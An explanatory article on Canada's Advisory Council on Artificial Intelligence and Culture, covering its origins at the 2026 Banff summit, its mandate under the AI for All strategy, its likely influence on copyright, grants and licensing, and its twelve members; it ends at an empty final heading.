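# Canada's Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence and Culture

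## How the council came to be created

The Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence and Culture has 12 members who advise the Canadian government and the cultural sector on AI's effects on the arts and creative industries. Two federal ministers, Marc Miller and Evan Solomon, named its members on 19 November 2026 and convened its first meeting, according to Canadian Heritage's *Ministers Miller and Solomon announce members of the Advisory Council* (2026). They had promised the council eight months earlier, at the end of a summit in Banff, Alberta.

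### Why AI both worries and attracts creative industries

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music or video on request. Developers build it by training a model, which means adjusting it using large collections of text, images, sound or video. A text model is trained to predict the next word of an existing passage. A program compares each prediction with the word the author wrote, then slightly changes the model's internal numbers to make that word more likely next time. After an enormous number of these corrections, the model can write new passages. Image generators are usually trained differently, often by removing random noise that developers have added to pictures, but they also depend on a large stock of existing works.

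Much of that stock is under copyright, and training involves copying it. One way to make the copying lawful is licensing, in which a rights holder permits the use of a work on agreed terms, usually for payment. Collective licensing covers many works at once. Creators' groups in Canada want licensing. They fear the other option, a text and data mining exception in copyright law, which would let people copy works for computer analysis without permission.

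Concerns about AI in the arts go beyond money. In CP24's *National summit on AI, culture openly discusses potential threats to Canadian artists*, Avery Swartz, who co-leads the training initiative AI Skills Lab Canada, spoke of lost jobs, misinformation and copyright, and said that arts organisations were concerned about "control, credit and compensation". Shortly before the summit, the Indigenous Curatorial Collective, which supports Indigenous artists and curators, took artists' work down from a cloud system to keep AI companies from collecting it, according to CTV News.

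Generative AI also has admirers in the arts. Samuel Tétreault, a co-founder of the Montreal circus company Les 7 Doigts de la Main, told CTV News that performing artists would do better to learn the tools, since the technology is not going away. A House of Commons committee heard both sides. Its report, *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on the Creative Industries*, lists greater efficiency, competitiveness and safety among the benefits, and the use of copyrighted works for training among the challenges.

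### Which department does what

Miller is Minister of Canadian Identity and Culture, and his department is Canadian Heritage. Solomon is Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation. The national AI strategy, AI for All, belongs to another department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED). Prime Minister Mark Carney launched the strategy on 4 June 2026 (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), and Solomon presented it in Montreal the next day (Government of Canada, *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2026).

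ISED and Canadian Heritage both give policy advice on copyright, but the industry minister is responsible for the Copyright Act and the heritage minister supports that work on cultural matters, according to the Copyright Board's *Copyright Policy*. Neither Miller nor Solomon, the two ministers who set up the culture council, is the industry minister, so a proposal to amend the statute that many artists care about most would need a third minister's support.

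ISED had already consulted Canadians on copyright and generative AI between October 2023 and January 2024. The consultation covered training, the ownership of AI-generated content and liability when that content infringes copyright. *Feds release report on stakeholder concerns regarding copyright and generative AI policies* (Khan, 2025) reported that the responses, published in February 2025, showed sharp divisions. When the government began work on a new AI strategy later that year, people in the arts wanted to know what part Canadian Heritage would play in AI policy. *Canada's National AI Strategy*, a brief by Godbillon-Vasseur and Kramer for the Cultural Policy Hub at OCAD University in Toronto, traces this question to the start of the public consultation on the strategy in October 2025. A joint council under both ministers partly answers it.

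### The Banff summit

The government announced the National Summit on Artificial Intelligence and Culture on 14 January 2026. Its four aims, according to the Government of Canada's *Summit on artificial intelligence and culture to be held in Banff, Alberta* (2026), were to explore how AI and culture interact and what that means for policy, connect cultural organisations with Canada's AI researchers and companies, demonstrate responsible Canadian AI products, and look at training needs. Copyright dominated the event, although none of the aims mentioned it.

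The summit ran from 15 to 17 March at the Banff Centre for Arts and Creativity, which hosted it jointly with the federal government. Miller and Solomon both attended. The fullest account is the organisers' report, the Government of Canada's *What We Heard at The National Summit on Artificial Intelligence and Culture*. It lists 314 participants, from cultural organisations, technology companies, universities, Indigenous organisations, unions and all levels of government, along with a delegation of students.

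The organisers divided the programme into three "pillars". Build covered making AI tools that meet creators' needs, Protect covered copyright, transparency and the place of human creativity, and Empower covered skills and the use of AI inside cultural organisations. Each pillar had an opening talk and a panel, followed by discussions in groups of about 20 to 35 people. Canadian Heritage used AI-supported tools to transcribe and summarise these discussions. Staff then reviewed and analysed the results, and selected participants checked the report before publication.

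The report quotes participants without naming them and indicates support with words such as "many" and "some". Readers can learn which concerns came up often, but not how many people held them or whether the technology companies that took part agreed. Canadian Heritage also chose whom to invite, so the discussions do not measure opinion across the cultural sector.

The most persistent complaint was a lack of trust. Participants said that people in the arts knew about AI and were interested in it, but held back because of unsettled legal and ethical questions, above all the use of copyrighted works without consent. "You can't have a tool that's based on stolen work," one of them said. They asked developers to disclose what they train on, to license and pay for it, and to keep AI-generated works distinct from human ones. Several of these requests depend on disclosure. For example, a songwriter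 who cannot find out whether a company used a song will struggle to ask for payment. Many saw collective licensing as practical because a developer could clear many works in one agreement. But the organisers recorded a lack of consensus on basic concepts, including what counts as "use" of a work.

Participants also objected that technology companies tend to consult artists after a system is already built, when little can change. They wanted creators involved from the first stage of research, arguing that the tools would then meet real needs, such as help with repetitive tasks, and that artists would have more reason to trust them. During the discussions, they repeatedly cited the opening performance by Les 7 Doigts, which combined a live acrobat with AI-generated visuals, as an example of technology adding to a performer's work rather than replacing it.

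Participants' third demand was for Canadian control of computing power, data storage and large AI models, so that the cultural sector would depend less on American companies. Some thought partnerships with other countries would also reduce this dependence, and participants stressed the need for a clear definition of "sovereign AI". Indigenous participants had a more concrete idea of such control, and one described an AI system that her community was developing with its own data, in a closed environment under its own rules. This is a form of data sovereignty, which means that a country or people controls how others hold, share and use data about or from them. Non-Indigenous participants repeatedly cited such projects as examples to follow. The keynote speaker, the Métis entrepreneur Shani Gwin, had earlier warned that AI can reproduce old colonial falsehoods when Indigenous people have no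 say in how it is governed.

The discussions of skills were less heated. Participants said that individual artists were often already using AI, while the organisations around them had no policy on it and were unsure about insurance and who is liable for what an AI system produces. Some distinguished assistive AI, which they saw as helping with existing work, from generative AI, which they associated with lost jobs.

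The Canadian League of Composers, which took part in the summit, wrote that Protect "quickly became the overarching theme". Loud applause followed a speech in favour of licensing by Andrea Kokonis of SOCAN, which collects royalties for Canadian songwriters and composers, and Marie-Julie Desrochers of the Coalition for the Diversity of Cultural Expressions (CDCE), an alliance of Canadian cultural organisations. According to the League, Miller later declined to comment when asked whether he would rule out a text and data mining exception. But he said that he had no intention of reopening the Copyright Act and that creators must be paid for the use of their work. The day after the summit, CDCE (2026) called those statements encouraging but regretted "the lack of firm commitments".

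The organisers' report ends each of its three main parts with a list of possible actions, 25 in all. They include disclosure rules for AI developers, shared computing facilities and clearer guidance on liability. The organisers note with every list that the actions are neither formal recommendations nor consensus views. Nobody at Banff voted on them, and the government did not promise to carry them out. The culture council can use the lists, which are unranked, as a source of subjects to take up.

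The council was the only new institution to come out of the summit. Miller and Solomon announced it on 17 March, in a public conversation that closed the event. Solomon said the summit had shown the need for the cultural and technology sectors to stop working separately, and for something that would continue after the three days in Banff. The council would be a continuing forum reporting to both ministers. Several participants welcomed the idea and asked for members from different regions and disciplines, including Francophone and Indigenous people. Six of the summit's speakers and panellists later joined the council.

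### Eight months from promise to first meeting

In a release the same day, *Leaders, creators and innovators come together at Canada's first-ever national summit* (2026), the Government of Canada wrote that it "will establish" the council but gave no date. The Canadian League of Composers understood that the council would have 12 rotating members. The members were not named until November.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
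|---|---|---|
| 14 January | The government announces the Banff summit | Government of Canada |
| 17 March | Miller and Solomon promise the culture council as the summit closes | Government of Canada |
| 4 June | Carney launches the national strategy, AI for All | Prime Minister of Canada |
| 2 October | Carney launches a separate body, the Prime Minister's National Council on Artificial Intelligence | ISED |
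| 19 November | Miller and Solomon name the culture council's members and convene its first meeting | Canadian Heritage |

The strategy came out 24 weeks before the council had any members, so the council did not help write it. The cultural sector had other ways to give its views. The government had said in March that the Banff discussions would help inform the strategy, and Godbillon-Vasseur and Kramer list the summit among the events where people gave feedback. Solomon's foreword to ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* mentions arts and culture organisations among those the government heard from.

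It is hard to tell how much difference this made. ISED put trust at the centre of the strategy, as the condition for wider use of AI, and participants in Banff had argued much the same. For them, though, trust meant consent, payment and disclosure of training data, while ISED's main measures for building trust are privacy and online safety laws, a certification scheme for AI products, and more testing of AI models. Godbillon-Vasseur and Kramer found nothing in the strategy on the use of artists' work to train AI, and no mention of copyright reform, despite what they describe as vocal pressure from the sector. The strategy includes a fund for creators who want to use AI, but culture is not among the five sectors in which ISED plans to concentrate investment.

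By November, the government had already chosen its priorities and announced most of the large sums. The council can still affect how departments carry out the strategy. Much of that remains open, because when Godbillon-Vasseur and Kramer wrote their brief, the government had not said which department would spend what, who would be responsible for each policy or when results were due. ISED has also committed to reviewing and updating the strategy as the technology changes, which gives the council a chance to argue for the measures on training and payment that the first version left out.

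## What the council is asked to do

The culture council gives advice, and neither of the government's two main announcements about it mentions a power to make rules, spend money or settle disputes. Its mandate is a sentence or two long, and the government reworded it between March and November.

### How the mandate changed

The March wording below is from the Government of Canada's release at the close of the Banff summit, and the November wording is from the Canadian Heritage release naming the members.

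| | March 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the council helps | "government and the creative sector" | "the government and the cultural sector" |
| What it provides | "ongoing advice and insight" | "ongoing advice and insight" |
| Purpose of the advice | To support both protection and opportunities | "to guide implementation of Canada's National AI Strategy" |
| Problems | "the protection of Canada's cultural industries" | "the unique challenges facing the sector" |
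| Opportunities | "growth and innovation" | "adoption and innovation" |

In both versions, the council helps the government and people in the arts respond to changes that AI brings, by giving continuing advice rather than a single report. Miller and Solomon shared responsibility for the council throughout.

The largest change is that the council's advice is now specifically meant to guide the government as it carries out AI for All. This is partly because the strategy did not exist in March. But the new wording also ties the council to a plan that leaves out copyright.

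In the description of the council's task, "challenges" also replaced "protection". If magazines started using AI-generated pictures instead of commissioning illustrators, a council asked about protection would look for ways to keep the illustrators in work, while one asked about challenges could either do that or recommend courses to help them change jobs. The change may mean little, because elsewhere in the November release Canadian Heritage wrote that creators need a voice so that AI "protects Canadian creativity and diversity of expressions", and Solomon spoke of protecting the value of human creativity.

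Finally, "growth" became "adoption", which means the use of AI by people and businesses. Adoption is the central aim of the strategy, in which ISED set a target of raising the share of Canadian businesses that use AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. A book publisher that licensed its back catalogue to an AI developer could earn more money without using AI, which would count as growth but hardly as adoption. The November wording could still cover such a deal, because it also mentions innovation.

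It is less clear whether the council may advise on matters outside the strategy. On a narrow reading it may not, and copyright would be off limits. On a broader reading, its general task of helping the government and the sector with rapid change covers any effect of AI on the arts. The broader reading has more evidence behind it. Canadian Heritage plans to rotate the membership as "new questions and emerging issues arise", which would make little sense if the council could discuss only a fixed list of measures. *Jeremy de Beer to help Canada navigate the complex impact of AI*, the University of Ottawa's announcement of its law professor's appointment to the council, opens with the debate over fair access to protected works and payment for their use in training, so the university, at least, seems to expect copyright to come up. Ministers who wanted to avoid copyright could still point to the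 narrower wording.

### Who receives the advice

The council reports to both Miller and Solomon, according to the Government of Canada's report on the summit. This suits questions that involve both departments. For example, a proposal that publicly funded artists disclose their use of AI concerns both cultural funding, which is Miller's field, and AI policy, which is Solomon's. But each minister could leave a difficult recommendation to the other. Neither has explained publicly what happens if they disagree about the council's advice.

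Other parts of the government will also carry out the strategy, including the National Research Council, a federal research agency, and the regional development agencies. The advisory council does not report to them. Solomon is the minister responsible for the regional agency for southern Ontario, but the advisory council would depend on its two ministers to pass its views on to most of the others.

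Journalists have described the council's audience differently. Legree (2026) wrote in *Music Publishers CEO, academics appointed to federal council for AI and culture* that its task is to give policy advice to the federal government. Lexpert's *Federal government to launch artificial intelligence and culture advisory council*, published after the March announcement, described it as working with both the government and the creative sector. The summary at the top of BetaKit's *Feds establish AI advisory council for culture* (2026) describes the council as advising "government and industry", but the body of the article refers to the government and the arts-and-culture sector.

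"Industry" here probably means the cultural industries, such as publishing, film, music and games, because Canadian Heritage wrote of helping the cultural sector and did not mention advising AI developers. It did not explain what the help would be, but general guidance is most likely. For instance, a small theatre considering AI to translate its surtitles needs to know whether the supplier will keep the script, whether it may use the script for training, and who is liable if the translation is wrong. The council could publish a list of such questions. The theatre would be free to ignore the list, and would still need its own lawyer for advice on a particular contract.

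The council can help the sector in this way only if it publishes at least some of its work. A confidential memo to two ministers might improve policy, but it would not help the theatre choose a supplier.

### Advice, consultation, regulation and decisions

The council's advice comes from its appointed members, whereas a consultation takes comments from the public. Canadian Heritage opened a consultation on a proposed tax credit for artists on 27 November 2026, eight days after naming the council's members (Canadian Heritage, *Government of Canada launches consultations on the Canada Creative Credit*, 2026). The credit would give tax relief on up to $45,000 of qualifying income. Artists, the organisations that represent them and the public have until January 2027 to comment on its design, who should qualify and possible barriers.

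A consultation like this one is open to many people, but it deals with one proposal and then ends. The culture council is a small group chosen by ministers, and it can return to a subject as it develops. Its members may learn enough to notice problems that one round of comments would miss. But 12 people cannot speak from experience about the work of everyone in Canada's cultural sector, so the government will still need to consult.

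Ministers, the cabinet and Parliament make the decisions. On 8 November, Miller announced how the government would distribute $600 million in support for the audio and audiovisual sectors, according to Canadian Heritage's *Budget 2026* (2026). The culture council had no members at the time. If a similar program were proposed now, its members could suggest who should receive money and on what conditions, and Miller could accept or reject their suggestions.

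The council has no known regulatory powers, meaning powers under legislation to make or enforce rules that other people must obey. If its members thought a company had copied songs unlawfully to build a music generator, they could not demand the company's records, fine it or order it to stop. They could report their concerns to the ministers, and the songwriters could sue.

### Conditions on a grant

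The council probably has the most influence over the details of public funding. For example, officials designing a federal grant program that might fund a dance work made with AI have to decide which conditions to attach. They might require artists to name the AI tools they use, or pay only for tools whose developers have licensed the works they train on. The council could recommend one of these conditions, comment on a draft or warn of side effects. According to the Government of Canada, participants at the Banff summit had already suggested that governments use funding and procurement to require transparency and respect for copyright from the AI systems they support.

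The stricter condition would reward developers who pay for works. But the choreographer cannot check whether a tool qualifies if its developer does not disclose the training data, and there might be few suitable tools left. Naming the tools would be easy for artists and would give officials useful information, but it would put little pressure on developers. This is a good subject for the council because people who make art, negotiate licences or build AI systems can tell officials how each condition would work in practice.

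The minister responsible for the program would make the decision, subject to the government's spending rules. The conditions would bind the people and organisations that accepted the money. An AI company that received no public money could continue its existing practices, although it might change them if enough grant holders asked for licensed tools.

### An amendment to the Copyright Act

The council has a much less direct role when the proposal is to change the law. Its members could urge Miller and Solomon to support a duty to disclose training data, for example, and explain how it would affect a small press or a game studio. The two ministers would have to persuade the industry minister, who is responsible for the Copyright Act, and the rest of the cabinet. If they succeeded, the government could introduce a bill, which the House of Commons and the Senate would both have to pass. A parliamentary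 committee could invite council members to give evidence, as it could anyone else, but the council would have no vote.

The council could more easily help prevent an amendment to the Act than help secure one. Miller said in March that he had no intention of reopening the Act, which a text and data mining exception would require. Members who oppose an exception can therefore ask him to keep to his position, while those who want new duties for AI developers would have to ask him to change it if those duties require an amendment.

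### A private licence

When a publisher licenses its books to an AI company, the government does not normally take part. The two companies agree on which books the licence covers, how much the developer pays, what it may do with the books and how long the agreement lasts. The publisher can license only the rights it holds, which depend in part on its contracts with authors. If one side breaks the agreement, the other can go to court. The council cannot set the price or cancel the deal, and its mandate does not entitle it to see the contract.

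The council could still influence later agreements, for example by publishing a list of terms for publishers to ask for, such as a record of which books the developer used, a limit on other uses, and a clear rule about whether the company may keep using a model after the licence ends. The last term matters because deleting copies of the books does not undo how training changed the model. The council could also advise the government to support collective licensing, which participants in Banff wanted it to explore. Small publishers might benefit most, since they often cannot afford to negotiate with a large company on their own.

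The council's guidance on licences could affect its members' employers. A member whose organisation sells licences has reason to recommend strict terms, and one whose company buys them has reason to prefer loose ones. Both may know more about the market than an official, so their advice is valuable as long as readers know about those interests.

### The cultural measures in AI for All

Much of the council's work depends on what the government promised in the strategy, because the November mandate centres on it. These are the measures closest to culture, as ISED set them out, with amounts in Canadian dollars.

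| Measure | What the government promised | Amount given |
|---|---|---|
| Creative technology | A Creative Technology Program to support creators "in using AI on their own terms" | $50 million |
| French | Work on the adoption of tools that protect and promote French, and equal performance in both official languages for AI systems used within government | None |
| Indigenous-led AI | Support for Indigenous-led projects that strengthen cultural expression and languages | None |
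| Watermarking | Work on transparency, including watermarks on AI-generated content | None |
| Certification | A Canada Trusted AI Certification program to help people identify trustworthy products | None |
| AI skills | A National AI Literacy Initiative with entry-level courses open to all Canadians | None for the initiative as a whole; $30 million for CanCode, which funds free digital skills courses for schoolchildren and teachers |

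The Creative Technology Program is the only measure in the strategy that sets aside money for artists, and ISED described it in a single sentence. ISED did not say over what period the $50 million will be spent, so the annual budget is unknown. It also did not say who can apply, what the money can pay for or which department will run the program. The sum is one-twelfth of the $600 million that the government promised the audio and audiovisual sectors in November.

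The phrase "on their own terms" could lead to quite different programs. Officials could help artists buy existing AI products, which would spread the money widely and raise the number of people using AI. They could instead pay for artists and engineers to build tools together, using works the artists have agreed to share. That would help fewer people but come closer to what participants in Banff asked for. The council could usefully advise on this choice because it affects everything else about the program.

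The firmest promise on French is that the government's own AI systems "will perform equally well in both official languages". Officials could test this by giving a system the same tasks in English and French and comparing the results. The promise does not cover the commercial products that a novelist in Quebec or a Francophone theatre in Manitoba might use. For those, ISED promised only to work on the adoption of suitable tools. Mark Carney was more ambitious in his launch speech, transcribed in *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada's new national artificial intelligence strategy*. He called for more French in AI systems and for tools in both official languages.

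ISED wants AI to capture French idioms, expressions and cultural contexts. A model needs many examples to do this well, and some of the best examples of Canadian French are in copyrighted books, songs and films. Developers will need a licence from the copyright holders, or a legal basis for using the works without one.

The government's plans for Indigenous-led AI build on three existing efforts: Canadian Heritage's Indigenous Languages Program, the National Research Council's Indigenous Languages Technology Program, and First Languages AI Reality, a project at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. ISED also wrote of developing shared standards for training AI on Indigenous data and of helping communities create their own language models and cultural heritage systems. It promised to support Indigenous self-determination, meaning that Indigenous peoples decide how to build and use AI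 in their own contexts. Godbillon-Vasseur and Kramer noted, however, that the strategy does not explicitly address Indigenous sovereignty. The council can advise ministers on how to support these projects, but self-determination means the communities should make the main choices.

A watermark is a signal that software adds to an image, recording or text so that another program can recognise it as AI-generated. It could help a listener tell a synthetic song from a human performance, though people can sometimes remove or damage watermarks. Watermarking meets only one of the demands for transparency that artists made in Banff, because it does not reveal which songs a developer used for training.

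Certification could do more, depending on what the assessors examine. A tool whose developer copied novels without permission could still earn the label if they check only safety and privacy, but checking training data as well would give developers a commercial reason to license works. Participants in Banff suggested a certification scheme for the cultural sector in which independent assessors would check transparency and respect for copyright. Godbillon-Vasseur and Kramer found no practical details in the strategy about whether regulations and audits would apply to the development of AI systems, to their outputs or to the results that users get. The law firm Blakes said it is unclear whether the government has prepared legislation to support its plans for watermarking and certification. The criteria appear to be still open, so the council could argue for including consent and payment in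 a program that the government has already promised, and a voluntary label might not require a change to the Copyright Act.

The AI skills measures are much broader. ISED aims to reach 1 million students starting post-secondary education and more than 3,000 schoolteachers, and to offer courses through public libraries and community organisations. Godbillon-Vasseur and Kramer found no specific funding for these courses. The courses will include "sector-relevant modules", and the council could ask for one on the arts, covering contracts, rights and liability as well as how to use the tools. One participant in Banff said the most successful uses of AI had been built into software that people already used every day. A course for film editors might therefore work better inside their editing software than as a general lecture about AI.

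Carney also promised every post-secondary student, including those at art schools, access to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for their users. Godbillon-Vasseur and Kramer pointed out that the strategy does not explain who will develop these agents or how much control universities will have over them. An art school might reasonably want to know what happens to the work its students upload.

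The government's plan to give people legal tools against deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos of a person) also matters to artists, although it is outside the cultural sections. Participants in Banff worried about companies copying performers' voices and likenesses without consent, and some thought existing law might not fully deal with this. The law firm Baker McKenzie expects legislation on a few problems, including deepfakes, rather than one comprehensive AI law. The council could ask for the rules to cover cloned singing voices and digital copies of actors, as well as the sexual and political deepfakes that ISED emphasised.

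Godbillon-Vasseur and Kramer suggested using the AI Missions Program, which pays for large projects with a public benefit, to support arts and heritage. Under the current plan, the first mission has $200 million for health, and ISED wrote that later missions will go to other priority sectors, which do not include culture. The council would have to persuade the government to widen the program before the arts could have their own mission.

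### What the government has launched since June

The measures known to have started by early December 2026 are general. Solomon has unveiled the National AI Literacy Initiative, according to a photo caption in BetaKit. On 25 September the government announced funding for 10,000 work placements for young people (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Government of Canada invests in 10,000 AI-related work placements for young Canadians*, 2026). On 13 October it made another $500 million available to help businesses use AI and bring Canadian AI products to market (Federal Economic Development Agency for Southern Ontario, *Government of Canada expands support to adopt and commercialize artificial intelligence*, 2026).

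An arts organisation or a young designer might benefit from some of these programs, but none is specifically for culture. The Creative Technology Program does not appear to have opened. If officials are still designing it, council members can comment on the conditions before anyone applies. The conditions will be harder to change once artists have signed grant agreements.

### The cultural data strategy

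The Government of Canada says that by March 2026 it had also arranged for Mila to guide the development of a cultural data strategy for AI. Cultural data can include digitised books and recordings, museum catalogues, and metadata such as a work's title, creator and date. The strategy would have to deal with who may use such data, for what purposes and with whose consent.

In AI for All, ISED called data "a strategic national asset" and promised $200 million for two health data projects, but Godbillon-Vasseur and Kramer found no mention of cultural data. The work with Mila therefore seems to be separate from the national strategy, and it is unclear whether the council will have any part in that work. On a strict reading of the November mandate, it would not. That would be a strange omission, because access to archives and other collections affects both the quality of Canadian AI models and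 the income of the people who own the works.

The actions the Government of Canada listed after the summit show what the choices might be. One was to let developers train Canadian AI systems on archival collections and data from the cultural sector, with safeguards for consent and intellectual property. Another was to create data trusts, in which an independent body manages data on behalf of the people who provide it. Suppose a broadcaster holds 40 years of radio drama. A trust could let a university use the recordings for research, charge a company for training on them, and refuse requests to imitate a particular actor's voice. But the broadcaster would first have to find out who owns the rights to each script and performance, which can be slow and expensive for old recordings. The council could advise on whether public money should pay for that work.

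### How the council works

Canadian Heritage has published the members' names and affiliations and said that the ministers chose them for their expertise and experience. In early December 2026, the council's terms of reference, which normally set out an advisory body's tasks and procedures, were not readily available. It was also hard to find out who chairs the council, how long members serve, whether they are paid, how they handle conflicts of interest, how often they meet and whether they will publish their advice. The government may already have settled some of these points.

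Terms of reference could resolve the doubt about copyright and establish whether members may choose their own subjects or only answer questions from the ministers. If ministers control the agenda, they can keep an awkward subject off it without having to reject the council's advice. The choice of chair also matters, because a chair usually has a large say in what a group discusses and how it reports its disagreements.

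The planned rotation of members brings in people who know about new problems, but members who leave after a year may never see whether the government followed their recommendations. Fixed terms would give members some independence, because a minister could not quietly replace a critic mid-term. Pay affects who can serve, because a freelance musician may have to turn down work to attend meetings that an industry association's employee can usually attend during paid hours.

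Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid on a council whose members need practical experience. The government could require members to declare their financial interests and to leave the room when the council discusses a grant their employer hopes to receive. Banning anyone with a financial interest would go too far, because it would exclude many of the people who understand licensing best.

Publishing the advice would let artists and AI companies check it for mistakes and see whether ministers acted on it. But members might speak less openly if they expected every remark to appear in public, so the council could publish its conclusions and any dissenting views without naming who said what. ISED has published records of an older AI advisory council, which is a federal precedent for making at least part of such work public.

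## The members and the interests they come from

Canadian Heritage named 12 members, and both the University of Ottawa and Legree, a reporter for The Wire Report, gave the same number. BetaKit reported 14, but its article links to the government's list of 12, and the five members it names are all on that list. One guess is that BetaKit added the two ministers. Another is that it counted organisations instead of people, which would also give 14 because the government listed two organisations each for Brenda O'Farrell and Afsoon Soudi.

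Twelve also matches the number people heard in Banff. The government's release at the end of the summit gave no number, but two arts groups that attended reported it. It appears in the Canadian League of Composers' *National Summit on Artificial Intelligence and Culture* and in IMAA's *Summary of National Summit on AI and Culture* (2026), by the national director of the Independent Media Arts Alliance.

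### Who the members are

Six members come from organisations that represent or support cultural businesses and workers. Three work for companies or institutes that develop AI, two are university professors, and one comes from an organisation concerned with First Nations data.

| Member | Organisation | What it does | Known view of AI, or work on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel Bischoff, director of policy | Directors Guild of Canada | Represents directors, designers, editors and other film and television workers | Spoke in Banff about adopting AI in the arts |
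| Jeremy de Beer, law professor | University of Ottawa | Teaching and research | Studies intellectual property and open innovation |
| Jonathan Dewar | First Nations Information Governance Centre | Helps First Nations govern their own data | The centre promotes First Nations control of data |
| Stéphanie Hénault, director of legal affairs | Association nationale des éditeurs de livres | Represents French-language book publishers | Spoke in Banff about protecting creative work |
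| Yves Jacquier, executive director | Ubisoft La Forge | Research unit of the video game company Ubisoft | Develops AI for making games |
| Samantha Kaine, founder and CEO | Independent Media Producers Association of Creative Talent (IMPACT) | Opposes racism in the media industries | No stated position known |
| Pascale Landry, director general | Compétence Culture | Works on training for Quebec's cultural workforce | Presented a study of AI skills in the arts |
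| Margaret McGuffin, CEO | Music Publishers Canada | Represents companies that manage rights in songs | Wants songwriters to receive payment |
| Brenda O'Farrell | Consortium of Official Language Minority Community Media; Quebec Community Newspapers Association | Represent local media for English speakers in Quebec and French speakers elsewhere | No stated position known |
| Sean Power, CEO and co-founder | Musical AI | Develops technology for tracing and licensing music in AI systems | Spoke in Banff about protecting creative work |
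| Amor Provins, product owner for startups | Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) | One of Canada's three national AI institutes | Supports AI startups |
| Afsoon Soudi, assistant professor | Creative AI Hub, Toronto Metropolitan University | Research and teaching on AI in the creative industries | Considers human creativity and review indispensable |

In CTV News' *Really important to get this right*, McGuffin said, "We want to make sure the songwriter gets paid," and complained that services such as ChatGPT distribute music without paying artists. She also wanted rights owners, including the publishers in her association, to be able to develop new songwriters.

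Hénault also works for rights holders. Her association's members publish many of the books that could improve AI models' Canadian French, so they have something valuable to sell and a reason to object if developers use it without permission.

Power and Jacquier both know how companies build AI systems. Power's company, Musical AI, tries to work out how much particular songs influenced an AI-generated track, so that developers can pay the songs' owners. Jacquier's company, Ubisoft La Forge, develops tools for Ubisoft's own studios. Jacquier can tell ministers what happens when a large company introduces AI to teams of artists, designers and programmers, including which tools those teams stop using.

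Landry and Soudi work on skills. In Banff, Landry presented a study of 500 people in Quebec's cultural sector, according to the Government of Canada. IMAA's director, who heard the presentation, wrote that the survey dated from 2024 and found widespread ambivalence about using AI in everyday work. Respondents did not understand the technology well and worried about privacy and ethics. A course could improve their understanding, but it would not reassure an illustrator who objects to how a developer obtained its training data. Opinions may have shifted since 2024 because the tools have changed so much.

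In an article on generative AI and creative work, Soudi and the journalism professor Adamson wrote that people must check AI-generated content for quality and inclusivity. They wanted universities to spend less time teaching particular tools and more on curiosity, ethical reasoning and AI literacy. Before joining Toronto Metropolitan University, Soudi led commercial teams that built systems for recommending digital media, according to the university's *Welcome to the Creative AI Hub*. Such systems affect whether listeners come across new Canadian songs, so her experience could be useful even when the council is not discussing generative AI.

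Provins leads Amii's partnerships with investors and startup accelerators, which help young companies grow. She started in social work and later moved into design and manufacturing, according to Amii's *Amor Provins*. Amii also employs a director of AI trust and safety. Choosing Provins instead suits a mandate that emphasises adoption and innovation, though the ministers have not explained their choice.

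Kaine, a Jamaican-Canadian film and television producer, is one of the few members known to have made cultural works professionally. All Access' *Samantha Kaine* says she founded IMPACT to fight racism and discrimination against Black, Indigenous and other producers and creators of colour, including those with disabilities. She might ask whether an AI tool for assessing scripts gives lower scores to dialogue in Jamaican Patois, or whether small producers can afford the tools that large studios use.

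De Beer holds a research chair in innovation and intellectual property law and has advised governments in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America. He is well placed to judge whether a proposal needs a change in the law. O'Farrell is the only member from a news organisation. A small weekly newspaper might use AI to translate notices or transcribe council meetings, but it could lose website readers to AI services that summarise its articles.

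### First Nations principles for data

Dewar's organisation is a non-profit led by First Nations that runs surveys with First Nations communities and teaches people how to manage the results. It promotes the OCAP principles of ownership, control, access and possession, which First Nations representatives developed in the 1990s while working on a national health survey. Outside researchers and officials had long collected information about First Nations people without giving them much say in its use.

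Suppose a university archive holds recordings its researchers made decades ago of elders telling stories in Cree. Under the principle of ownership, the elders' community collectively owns the information in the recordings, much as a person owns their personal information. Control means the community decides how others collect, use and share that information at every stage of a project. Access means community members can hear the recordings wherever they are kept, and the community decides who else may hear them.

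Possession concerns the physical files. Whoever has them can copy or delete them, so a community that keeps the recordings on its own servers can enforce the other principles more easily. This matters especially for AI, because getting the files back does not undo a model's training on them.

Under copyright law, by contrast, the university may own the copyright in the recordings because its staff made them, and that copyright will eventually expire. The stories themselves may be too old for copyright, or have no identifiable author. An AI company could buy a licence from the university at full price and obey the Copyright Act without asking the community. Licensing is the main demand of Canada's creators' groups, but on its own it would not satisfy the First Nations principles. Dewar is well placed to explain this difference to the rest of the council.

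The principles usually take effect when communities, researchers and governments write them into agreements, since they do not have the force of a statute. Each First Nation can decide how to apply them, and they do not necessarily reflect what Inuit or Métis communities want. The actions that the Government of Canada recorded in Banff include strengthening Indigenous control over how others access, store, license and use data. Officials could use the four principles to turn that aim into grant conditions, such as requiring a project to keep its recordings on servers the community controls.

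### Experts or representatives

The government has not made clear whether it wants the members to act as expert advisers, who speak from personal knowledge, or as representatives, who speak for a group. A representative usually reports back to the group and may have to argue for its position even when they privately disagree.

Canadian Heritage wrote that the ministers chose members for "their expertise and experience", which suggests that members serve as individual experts. But it also listed an organisation beside every name and described some members as "industry and labour leaders" and "civil society stakeholders". Miller said that the cultural sector needed to help shape AI if people were to trust it. That reason for creating the council makes more sense if its members speak for the sector as well as for themselves.

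The difference would matter if, for example, the council discussed whether publicly funded films must disclose the use of AI in editing. As an expert, Bischoff could describe what editors already do and warn that a badly written rule would cover ordinary noise reduction. As a representative, he would first need to find out what the Directors Guild's members wanted. They might disagree, since a director may want a cheaper edit while an editor wants the work.

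Whether members serve as experts or as representatives of their organizations would also matter if one changed jobs. McGuffin could leave Music Publishers Canada and keep her seat if she served as an expert, but the seat would stay with the association if she served as its representative. The government could specify in the terms of reference which role members have.

For now, it is safest to regard the members as experts who know particular groups well. The two ministers appointed them, and there is no public sign that their organisations elected them to the council. A songwriter who dislikes McGuffin's advice can complain to her association but cannot vote McGuffin off the council. For the same reason, ministers could not honestly say that the cultural sector had agreed to a policy because all 12 members endorsed it.

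### Half the council spoke in Banff

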